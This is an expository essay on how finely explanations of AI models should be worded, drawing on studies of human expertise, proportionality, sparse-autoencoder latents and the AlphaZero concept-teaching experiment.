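The results may not carry over to abstract concepts, which many overseers use. In a 1984 study, Murphy and Wright asked groups with different amounts of clinical experience to list typical features of psychological disorders. The expert clinicians' categories were less distinct from one another than those of child counsellors and undergraduates. Tanaka and Taylor suggest in a footnote on this finding that abstract categories may be structured differently from object categories, or that the breeds and species they studied happened to be unusually distinct. A clinician who has seen the same symptom in several disorders may well trust it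 less as a sign of any one of them. If so, a finer diagnostic label could tell her less than a designer would expect from the bird experiments.

Expertise is also narrow. In *Beyond perceptual expertise*, Harel, Kravitz and Baker (2013) describe car experts who were very good at telling whether two pictures showed the same model of car, but no better than novices with aeroplanes. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that someone who owns a collie may be an expert on collies and call every other breed "dog". One person may therefore need different levels for different concepts in the same explanation, and a designer can't work out those levels from a job title.

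Training the reader is an alternative to changing the label. Hagen and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which novices learned to recognise birds, cars and invented objects at a more specific level. A wildlife survey that keeps the same volunteers for years could teach them to tell sparrow species apart, but a bank can't do much to train its loan applicants.

### The same trees, sorted for different jobs

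Experts on the same subject can group the same things differently. Medin and colleagues showed this in a 1997 study, which *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) describes and builds on. The participants were 24 tree experts from the Chicago area: 5 taxonomists in research and education, 9 landscapers, and 10 park maintenance workers, who plant, prune and remove trees. Each received cards with the names of 48 species and put together the ones that "go together by nature". They then merged their piles into larger groups, split them into smaller ones and explained each grouping.

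People in all three professions based most of their groups on botany or the trees' appearance, but they differed in the rest. Landscapers made the most groups based on use, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. Maintenance workers mainly added "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep. Taxonomists made no groups based on use.

"Weed tree" includes some maples but not others, along with trees that aren't maples, so it doesn't match any level of the botanical taxonomy. When a decision depends on a grouping like this, a designer who chooses only among "tree", "maple" and "silver maple" will miss the concept the park worker needs. If a model advises her on which trees to remove, "weak wood" might be more useful to her than any of those three.

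The professions also drew different conclusions from the same information. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, told Chicago tree experts about two new diseases. In one problem, disease A affected the eastern white pine and the weeping willow, and disease B affected two kinds of birch. The experts had to say which disease was likely to affect more of the other kinds of tree. One strategy is to choose the disease that affects the more varied pair, since whatever it attacks must be common to two very different trees. Taxonomists chose that disease 86% of the time, landscapers 71% and maintenance workers 27%.

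The maintenance workers thought about their predictions, often arguing that birches catch diseases easily and that people plant them everywhere, so a birch disease would have more chances to spread. The problem has no correct answer. The study can't fully separate the effect of the job from that of schooling, because the taxonomists and landscapers generally had more formal education. Even so, the groups made different predictions from labels at the same level, which suggests that choosing the right words may not lead all experts to the same prediction.

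Even one person may need different levels for different tasks. Coley and colleagues asked American students questions such as how likely it was that all fish have an enzyme that all trout have. The students expected a new fact to hold reliably across a category like "trout" or "oak", but not across "fish" or "tree". Yet in the 1976 experiments, "fish" and "tree" were the basic names for people like them. An auditor predicting a model's behaviour has to generalise in much the same way, so the best word for naming a picture may be too broad for predicting what the model will do.

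### The pigeon that pecks at red

The philosopher Stephen Yablo offers a simpler example of how a level of explanation can fit a question. He imagined a pigeon that pecks at anything red, including a scarlet triangle. The triangle was scarlet, red and coloured, but "red" seems to explain the peck best. "Scarlet" suggests that a crimson triangle would not have worked, and "coloured" suggests that a blue one would have.

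This idea, called proportionality, is that a cause should be neither more nor less specific than the effect requires. *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lemeire and Buijsman, 2025) discusses a version by the philosopher James Woodward, who prefers the explanation that more fully captures how the effect depends on the cause. We can apply it by imagining the supposed cause switched on and off while everything else stays the same. Only "red" then correctly predicts when the pigeon pecks. If the cause is "scarlet", a crimson triangle counts as off, but the pigeon still pecks. If it is "coloured", a blue triangle counts as on, but the pigeon doesn't peck.

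Proportionality suits the auditor very well, because the switching test tests her predictions. If a survey model keeps all pictures of birds and no others, "bird" is the only concept that passes the test.

The rule is less clear when a model responds to several unrelated things. Suppose the pigeon pecks at red and yellow but no other colour. A made-up concept, "redow", could cover both. Lemeire and Buijsman point out that "redow" would be the better word under a rival rule proposed by the philosopher Thomas Blanchard. Under that rule, the more abstract of two explanations is better unless the other is more specific in a technical sense, and "red" isn't more specific than "redow" in that sense. Most people would still rather hear "red" for a red triangle and "yellow" for a yellow one. Yet if the pigeon pecks at bright red, bright orange and bright yellow, "bright" seems better than the list.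 "Bright" and "redow" both cover several colours, so the number of colours can't explain why only "bright" is acceptable.

### The shortest program as a measure

Lemeire and Buijsman answer that brightness is a single property that can be checked directly, whereas a person checking for "redow" has to check for red and then for yellow. They make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A random string of 1,000 zeros and ones has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because a program can do little better than spell it out. A string of the same length that repeats "0001" has a much lower complexity, because the program only has to give the pattern and repeat it 250 times.

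The complexity of a concept is the length of the shortest program that can tell its members from everything else. Write this as K(S) for a set S. The set decomposes if someone can divide it into two different groups, S₁ and S₂, that together make up S, without making the description any longer:

K(S) = K(S₁) + K(S₂ given the program for S₁)

The equation has to hold only up to a constant. "Redow" decomposes because any program for it already contains one test for red and another for yellow. "Square" doesn't decompose into small and large squares, because a program would need a cut-off size to divide them, and the concept "square" doesn't contain one.

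To explain why a model classified a particular input as positive, Lemeire and Buijsman take the set of all inputs it classifies as positive and look for the largest group within it that contains the input and doesn't decompose. This group sets the level of the explanation. They then put the group into words. If it consists of big red rectangles, it is the overlap of three simpler concepts, "big", "red" and "rectangle", and the explanation should name all three. It should not add "four-sided", because every rectangle has four sides.

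The table applies this to the sparrow picture from the wildlife survey, for four imaginary models.

| What the model keeps | Explanation for the house sparrow picture |
|---|---|
| Every bird and nothing else | "Bird" |
| House sparrows only | "House sparrow" |
| House sparrows and grey squirrels | "House sparrow" |
| Only birds with notched tails | "Bird" and "notched tail" |

In the first row, "house sparrow" is too narrow, and "animal" is too broad because the model rejects other animals. The third row works like "redow". Sparrows and squirrels need separate tests, so the explanation for the sparrow picture mentions only sparrows. This is fine for a volunteer checking that picture, but an auditor would not learn about the squirrels from it. Lemeire and Buijsman also allow a more general explanation that joins the separate ones with "or", so the definition can suit either reader once someone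 specifies the question.

These answers are sensible, but nobody calculated them. Lemeire and Buijsman acknowledge that no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, and that its length depends somewhat on the programming language. They propose using the definition to compare candidate explanations, and argue that the shortest program is often obvious. The shortest program for "bird" is not obvious, though. The first row assumes that some recipe for recognising birds is shorter than a list of recipes for each species. This seems plausible because birds share features such as feathers and beaks, but nobody has written the program to check.

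The constant is a more technical worry. Mathematicians can ignore a fixed number of bits when strings grow without limit, but the concept "square" stays the same size. A program could separate squares with sides of exactly one centimetre from all other squares with one short extra instruction. If the constant is large enough to cover that instruction, "square" decomposes after all, and so would almost any other concept. The definition seems to need a rule for how many extra bits are too many.

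The shortest program can also differ from the one that the model runs. Two networks might accept the same pictures, one by responding to heads and the other to whole outlines. They would then have the same explanation, on a plain reading of the definition. Lemeire and Buijsman partly recognise this when they return to the pigeon. If a scientist found that red things, food and tickling all set off the same process in its brain, then "something stimulating" could be a good explanation, although from the outside it looks like a list. The right level may therefore depend on whether the overseer wants to predict what the model does or to understand how it does it.

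### When the right level is unfamiliar

Whether an explanation is proportional depends only on the model's behaviour, not on who reads it. Suppose the survey model keeps all passerines (the order of perching birds that includes sparrows, crows and robins) and rejects pigeons and ducks. The proportional concept is then "passerine", because "house sparrow" is too narrow and "bird" is too broad, but many volunteers will never have heard the word.

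The designer could teach the word, or use "bird" and accept some wrong predictions. She could also write "birds such as sparrows, crows and robins, but not pigeons or ducks". This last option makes the explanation longer, but it keeps the boundary in roughly the right place using only familiar words. It works because there are well-known examples both inside and outside the category, which won't be true of every concept inside a model.

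The level that suits the overseer's decision may also differ from the one that fits the model. Suppose the survey is counting house sparrows, but the model keeps every image of a bird. Explaining its choice as "house sparrow" to suit the volunteer's decision would hide the fact that the model isn't doing the job. A more useful explanation for her is "it kept this because it shows a bird; it does not check the species". A designer can use the decision to choose which distinctions to mention, but has to check the model's behaviour to find out whether it makes them.

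### Explanations for different audiences

Much of the practical work that takes this view sorts readers by role. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) combine the audiences that other researchers have named into five groups: developers and researchers, owners such as managers, regulators, domain experts such as doctors and bankers, and end users and the wider public. They argue that a good explanation for a developer may be a bad one for a user, and that researchers often write explanations from their own point of view.

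Bello and colleagues' framework produces explanations in three stages, which they call levels, though these are not levels in a taxonomy. The first stage draws on the model's inference and on knowledge of the field, and is meant to keep the explanation faithful. In the second, users help refine the explanation. In the third, a language model rewrites it in everyday language for people without specialist knowledge. Bello and colleagues support the proposal with illustrative case studies, which show what such a system could look like but don't show whether its readers make better decisions.

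Roles are a crude guide to granularity. The Chicago tree experts and the dog and bird experts would all count as domain experts, but they differed in the names they used, the groups they made and the predictions they drew. A designer would learn more from watching people work and asking which cases they need to tell apart. She could also use Tanaka and Taylor's naming task, which took about two seconds per picture, to find out which words come easily to readers, though these aren't necessarily the words they need.

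Tailoring explanations has a drawback that appears only when overseers have to deal with each other. Suppose a bank turns down a loan. The loan officer's screen gives the reason as "unstable income", the letter to the applicant cites "two months without a salary payment", and the auditor's log lists "irregular deposits". These could describe one fact at different levels, or three different facts. If the applicant proves that her salary was only late, it is unclear whether the officer's reason still holds. Even if each explanation suits its reader, the three people have no shared record to refer to when they disagree.

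One remedy is to keep a single record and derive every reader's version from it. This is safe when the versions only move up a taxonomy. If the record has "house sparrow", a program can show "bird" to a volunteer without adding anything false. Moving down is unsafe because, if the model responded only to "bird", a version for specialists that mentions house sparrows would describe a distinction the model never made. Groupings such as "weed tree" need an extra table listing which species count as weeds, and a landscaper and a botanist might disagree about the table.

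The record would have to be at least as fine-grained as the most demanding reader needs, but no finer than the distinctions the model makes. Knowing who the readers are isn't enough to choose its vocabulary, because the record has to serve all of them, including people who join the dispute later.

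## The case for reporting the model's own units

A shared record needs a vocabulary, which could come from the model itself. Proponents of this third view argue that words chosen for the reader's comfort can hide what the model does. Suppose the survey model has one unit for perched birds and another for flying birds, but none for birds in general. If the screen shows "bird" whenever either unit is active, a volunteer will expect the model to keep a picture of a swimming duck, and it may not. "Perched bird" and "flying bird" are clumsier labels, but they show which kinds of birds the model has units for. The bottleneck models that showed "notched tail" after responding to a bird's head had a similar problem.

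A model's units are harder to identify. The words of the input are one candidate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a syllogism proving that Socrates is mortal. An explanation that points to the word "Socrates" doesn't show whether the model was using it as a name, as the subject of a premise or just as a capitalized word. Single neurons are no better, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

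SAEs became popular because they seem to undo some of this sharing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) write that many researchers hoped to find what the paper calls a canonical set of units, one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit divides into smaller ones. If SAEs found such a set, nobody would have to choose how finely to describe a model, because the model's own units would determine the level of detail.

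### How training sets the granularity

The encoder of an SAE turns a vector x of the model's activations into one number per latent:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of weights, b_enc is a list of constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the numbers to zero and leaves none negative. A latent is active when its number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds x:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

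Each latent has its own column in W_dec, known as its decoder direction. An active latent adds this direction to the rebuilt vector, in proportion to its number. Training minimises this loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. S measures how far f(x) is from being sparse, and λ sets its weight. In SAEs that keep only the k largest entries of f(x), k controls sparsity instead of λ. Some designs add a term to revive latents that are never active.

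Engineers choose the dictionary size and λ (or k), and both settings affect how narrow the latents are, though neither depends on who will read the result. The latents in a small dictionary mostly represent common patterns, which tend to be broad, while a larger dictionary has room for rare and specific ones. A high λ (or low k) allows only a few latents to be active at once, so each must account for more of the input, which favours latents for particular combinations.

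### Why sparsity favours narrow latents

Leask and colleagues explain composition, in which a latent stands for a combination of simpler concepts, using a network that represents only coloured shapes. Each shape is a circle, square or triangle, and is red, green or blue. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active latents to reconstruct any coloured shape, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one.

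Both dictionaries rebuild the pictures perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. If S counts active latents, the penalty for a blue square is 2λ with six latents and λ with nine. A common alternative is to add up the latents' activity. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, the penalty is then 2λ with six latents and about 1.41λ with nine, because the two directions add up to one of length √2.

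Training therefore favours the nine combined latents once the dictionary has room for them, although they add no information and none of them represents "blue" alone. An overseer who wants to know whether colour affected a decision would have to notice that three latents share a colour. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 100 latents instead of 20.

Feature absorption has a similar cause. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent that responds to female names such as Mary, Lily and Jane. If another latent responds only to "Lily", its direction can include everything the broad latent would add. Keeping both active on "Lily" would raise the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training tends to switch the broad one off there, and it ends up responding to female names except Lily.

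This is easy to miss because the broad latent's strongest examples would still be names like Mary and Jane, so its label would probably still be "female name". If an auditor watches that latent to check whether a hiring model registers an applicant's sex, they will see no activity when Lily applies and could wrongly clear the model.

The best-known example of feature splitting involves base64, a way of writing any data as ordinary characters. As Leask and colleagues recount, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that a small SAE had one latent for base64 text, while a larger SAE had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Three latents can fit the activations more closely than one, and if each covers different cases, the larger SAE need not have more latents active at once.

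Splitting isn't always bad, since the narrower latents may reflect differences the model uses. It becomes a problem when no broad latent remains. Cao and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Someone who asks whether the model is responding to punctuation then has no single latent to check.

### One model, eight dictionaries

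Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size by training eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They kept the sparsity penalty the same and varied the dictionary size from 768 to 98,304 latents. The table shows four of the SAEs. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Dictionary size | Average latents active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
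| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the smallest and less than half the error, but only about nine more latents are active at once. An overseer would get a list of roughly the same length from any of the last three dictionaries, but the concepts on it would differ.

To find out what the extra latents do, the researchers moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which they call stitching. They compared decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. They classed a latent as novel if its closest match in the smaller dictionary scored below 0.7. Adding novel latents tended to reduce the smaller SAE's error, so these latents carried information the smaller SAE had lacked.

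They classed the others as reconstruction latents. Adding one of these usually made the error worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice, so the researchers had to swap them for the similar latents in the smaller dictionary. They added the novel latents first and then swapped in the rest, moving step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. The error fell on average at each stage.

In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 were novel compared with the smallest SAE, and adding them to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of these latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smallest SAE scored only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. A small dictionary can thus omit a concept entirely instead of describing it broadly, and a reader who sees only that dictionary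 can't tell that the concept is missing.

Some reconstruction latents had clearly split from one broad latent, but others resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. To investigate, the researchers trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

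The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into units that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sport, Ireland and words starting with R, among others, and one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-SAE's units closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so the large dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of the latents in a small one.

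A language model, not a person, tested these breakdowns by reading the descriptions of the units and picking the matching latent from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The units "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" would also fit Max Planck, and whatever distinguishes Einstein may be in the part that the meta-SAE missed. The experiment shows that the "Einstein" latent shares parts with other latents, but not that a reader could replace it with those parts without losing information.

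Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct, and they recommend trying several and choosing whichever suits the task. In one test, they picked the single latent that best identified a property such as a review's sentiment or a text's language, and the effect of dictionary size varied across the eight datasets. They offer no way to predict the best size, and they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

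This undermines the simplest version of the view, because all eight dictionaries describe the same activations in the same model. Someone chose how large each dictionary was and how many latents it allowed to be active, so an overseer who hears that an explanation uses "the model's own units" should ask about both choices.

### Keeping every level at once

One reply is that nobody has to choose a level of detail if the dictionary contains them all. A reader could start with a broad latent and then examine the narrower ones beneath it. Several research groups have built SAEs with this use in mind.

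Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, are named after Russian nesting dolls. Cao and colleagues explain that training makes the first part of the dictionary reconstruct the activations on its own, then a larger part, and so on up to the whole. This discourages absorption. The early latents must reconstruct the activations for "Lily" without the later ones, so reconstruction suffers if a "female name" latent among them doesn't fire on "Lily". In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, Matryoshka SAEs had clearly less splitting and absorption than ordinary SAEs. But Matryoshka SAEs don't record which narrow latents belong to which broad one.

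Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build that relation into the dictionary. Each broad latent has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 narrower latents. At most one of these can be active at a time, and only when the broad latent is active. To reconstruct the activations for "corgi", the SAE adds the direction for "dog" to a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

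The researchers trained this hierarchical SAE on a billion activation vectors, collected while Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, processed Wikipedia text in many languages. One version reconstructed activations as well as an ordinary SAE that needed four times the computation, and absorption was lower. The researchers also had 1,000 English passages translated into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each passage. On a scale from 0 (all the same) to 16 (none in common), English and French differed by 8.4, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE, so about half of the latents still changed with the language. The researchers assessed interpretability with automatic measures like these and by looking at examples themselves.

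The levels in these dictionaries don't always form a taxonomy. Muchane and colleagues show a broad latent for marriage with narrower ones for engagement, marriage and divorce, and they mention one for the San Francisco Bay Area with "Stanford" beneath it. Divorce is not a kind of marriage, and Stanford is a place within the Bay Area. A program that simplified explanations by moving up one level could turn "this text is about a divorce" into "this text is about a marriage". Moving from "house sparrow" to "bird" avoids this problem because every house sparrow is a bird.

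Researchers often treat one latent as the parent of another if it is active almost every time the other is. Cao and colleagues found that this test produces some strange pairs. A latent for times such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because it happened to be weakly active on those words. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on a fifth of all tokens, so it counted as the parent of many others.

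They therefore add a second test, which scores a possible parent p and child c by

S(p, c) = min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p)

Here d_c and d_p are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. The direction d\* represents the child's concept, and the researchers estimate it by training a classifier to detect when the child is active. The score is high only if both latents help rebuild that concept. The "time" latent scored high with its narrower time latents and low with the political one.

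Their Tree SAE assigns each narrow latent to a parent and lets it activate only when the parent does. On GPT-2 Small, it found substantially more pairs that met both conditions than other designs, and it did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption. Some pairs in the tree still did not meet the second condition, and because the structure was rigid, many latents never activated. A language model again judged how interpretable the latents were.

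In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) apply the idea to concept bottlenecks and do test it on people. They start with a model that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score. The vector for "contains vegetables" also carries information about which vegetables are in the picture. Their method, concept splitting, trains an SAE on those vectors and treats its latents as narrower concepts, such as "contains onions". They then train a new model on both the broad and narrow concepts, and annotators only have to label the broad ones.

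The extra detail reduced accuracy only slightly. On the CUB bird pictures, the new model named the species correctly 74% of the time, against 76% for the original. Correcting its narrower concepts usually improved its answers, though some corrections had no effect or made them very slightly worse. When an expert corrects the model by marking "contains onions" as present, the model also marks "contains vegetables" as present, but it marks the other narrow concepts under "contains vegetables" as absent. This rule makes sense for dog breeds, which exclude one another, but not for vegetables, since a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots.

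The user study had 20 participants and used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An image-and-text model named the narrower concepts. Participants agreed 68% of the time that a narrower concept was an example of the broader one or the same thing, compared with 4% for randomly chosen words. They agreed 55% of the time that a picture showed the concept assigned to it, compared with 1% for random pictures.

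These results are far better than chance, but 39% of the time people said that the picture did not show the named concept. The study doesn't show whether the latent picked out the wrong pictures or had the wrong name. Participants judged only names and pictures, and didn't use the hierarchy to predict the model's answers or catch its mistakes. Hill and colleagues leave open how finer choices would affect a user's mental workload.

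### The search for atoms

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defended the hope that Leask and colleagues had given up. In their theory, atomic units do exist, and SAEs obscure them when the dictionary is too small or the limit on active latents is too tight. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list:

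f(x) = Az(x)

In this formula, f(x) is the model's activation vector for the text x. The columns of A are the directions of M atoms, and z(x) gives the strength of each atom in the text, with at most K atoms present at once. Peng and colleagues assume that the directions are distinct enough and that the atoms combine freely. They prove that no other list of atoms can then describe every text exactly with fewer than K at a time, and that any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many.

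One example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree in a field, this person would need a second word that means "without the sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better.

The theorem requires the strengths of the atoms to vary freely, so the nine coloured shapes don't contradict it, even though they use one latent per picture instead of two. When strengths vary, a faint blue with a strong square points in a different direction from a strong blue with a faint square, and a single "blue square" latent can't rebuild both. If concepts in real models vary this way, the theorem gives good reason to expect atoms, but if many are simply on or off, combined latents can still do better.

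The theory also predicts that SAEs will find the most common atoms first, and that larger SAEs will keep the atoms smaller ones found and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the figure was at most 15%.

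The most surprising prediction is that broad latents that disappear through splitting should reappear in larger dictionaries. The table shows how often the latent for words starting with "a" activated on four groups of such words.

| Dictionary size | "ah-" words | "ab-" words | "ap-" words | "as-" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

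Peng and colleagues explain the dip by imagining an SAE with only a few latents for pets. With one, the best option is a general "pet" latent. With two, the latents become "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no single latent covers all pets. The SAE needs three to represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The dip for "a" disappeared when they let more latents be active in the smaller dictionaries, so tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting.

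This suggests another reading of the earlier results. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries had only 35 to 44 latents active on average, whatever their size. If the model uses more atoms than that at once, latents such as "Einstein" could result from this limit and not be evidence against atoms. The new experiments don't settle the matter, because they used embedding models and not the internal activations of a model that writes text. In addition, about 30% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs didn't persist. Peng and colleagues also use the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms when they break latents down, and those stand-ins might themselves divide in a larger dictionary.

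Zhang and Wang set out the properties of a good set of units. Units and concepts should match one to one, with every concept covered and no unused units, and only a few units should be active on any input. They point out that this presupposes an ideal number of concepts, but they don't say how to find it. With too few latents, an SAE must miss some concepts or mix them together, and with too many it will have unused latents or duplicates.

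They then tested more than 600 SAEs and found that the most dominant latents, those with the largest share of the total activity, had slightly less accurate labels and more near-duplicates than the rest. In one SAE, a latent for "the" and a latent for possessives such as "whose" were almost never active together, yet adding either one's decoder direction to the model's activations changed the model's output in nearly the same way. An overseer would read these latents as two different reasons, although they have much the same effect.

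In a third 2026 paper, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues question whether a tree is the right shape at all. They treat a concept as a set of examples and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. They used spelling because it has a perfect hierarchy, in which every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each group of words, they took the narrowest latent that was active on at least 70% of the words.

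Across 36 SAEs for Gemma 2-2B, only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs of groups had latents nested in the same way. In 39% of the pairs, both groups had the same latent, and in 29%, neither latent was nested inside the other. For instance, the latent for "tw" was nested inside the one for "w" instead of "t", because many latents responded to a letter near the start of a word, not only to the first letter.

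Spelling is a harsh test, since there is little reason for a language model to organise words as a dictionary does. But ordinary meanings had similar problems. For example, the latents for weekdays often fell outside the latent for "time". The SAEs did have some order of their own. When a latent fell inside a reasonably specific broader one, it made sense as a type of the broader one 70% of the time, as with Reuters and CNN under news media. Zhang and colleagues suggest a lattice, in which a latent can sit under several broader ones. That may describe the model better, but a reader who wants a simpler explanation then has several broader latents to choose from.

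### Where to stop reading

Even with a perfect tree, the overseer would have to choose which level to use. In their largest dictionary, Peng and colleagues found chains such as "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". If the survey model had a similar chain, the picture of the bird on the fence might activate "animal", "bird", "songbird" and "house sparrow" together. All four would be the model's own units and true of the picture.

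An active latent shows that the model represents something, but not that its decision depended on it. If the model keeps every picture of a bird, "house sparrow" may correctly describe its internal state, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the model kept the picture. The overseer could switch off one latent at a time and see whether the decision changes. If it changes only when she switches off "bird", she doesn't need a more specific explanation. This is like the test with the pigeon and the red triangle, except that she changes the model's activations instead of the picture.

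That test works for someone asking why the model kept this picture. Someone counting house sparrows has to read one level further down the tree to see that "house sparrow" made no difference. An auditor checking whether a model can recognise a particular person would want the narrowest active latent, even if it had no effect on the output. All three could use the same tree, but it doesn't show which level each of them needs.

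## The case for coining new words

After a designer picks a level in the model's tree, she still has to name what she finds there. Suppose the survey model has a unit that responds to small brown things on thin horizontal supports, such as a sparrow on a fence or a brown glove left on a railing. The label "bird" would be wrong, and the full description is too long to repeat on every screen. People who hold the fourth view would coin a word, perhaps "ferch", and teach it to the volunteers.

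Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for coining new words, which they call neologisms, because they think people and machines divide up the world differently. The two share some concepts, but each also has concepts the other lacks. Their example of a concept that people lack is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and may have come from a pattern that no human player had thought of. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share differ on close inspection.

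Old words can hide the differences between human and machine concepts. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name may lead a reader to assume that the unit treats sarcasm as a person would. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the match is only partial.

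Hewitt and colleagues also think a good new word has to be broad enough to reuse and narrow enough to inform. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one person's table would hardly ever apply again, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost no information. "Doomscroll" is fairly precise and "vibe" is vague, but both survived because people found them useful. Speakers try out many words and drop most of them, but a word that a designer coins for an audit tool hasn't been tested this way. Hewitt and colleagues give no procedure for choosing how broad such a word should be.

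A new word also needs what they call proximity: it should refer to something in the zone that the psychologist Lev Vygotsky described between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help. "Passerine" is in effect a new word for many survey volunteers. A keen birdwatcher could learn it from a few examples, but someone who can't yet tell a sparrow from a pigeon would need other lessons first. So a designer who coins words still has to know her readers, as the second view requires.

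### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers some evidence that people can learn concepts that only a machine had. The program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the activity of its network, so its concepts overlap with human ones. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and humans lacked.

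AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through many continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and a clearly worse one from the same search, and recorded the network's activations z at each step of both. They then looked for a vector v such that v · z was higher in the preferred continuation at every step. This vector represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the activity of its pieces. Reversing the comparison finds things the plan avoids. To filter out irrelevant information, they kept v sparse by minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

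This produced many vectors, some of which stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept was teachable. They collected positions in which the concept drove AlphaZero's plan, and used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. This version picked the same best move as the finished version less than 20% of the time. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For useful concepts, it improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

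A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from directions found in AlphaZero's games, and then from those found in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

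| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The changes were whole numbers of puzzles and went in both directions, so the standard error across the 13 concepts should be at least 0.3. The gain would still be distinguishable from zero, but less clearly.

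A bigger weakness is that all four players studied the selected concepts and none studied AlphaZero's solutions to random puzzles, a comparison the researchers had made with the student network. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong already look for such moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

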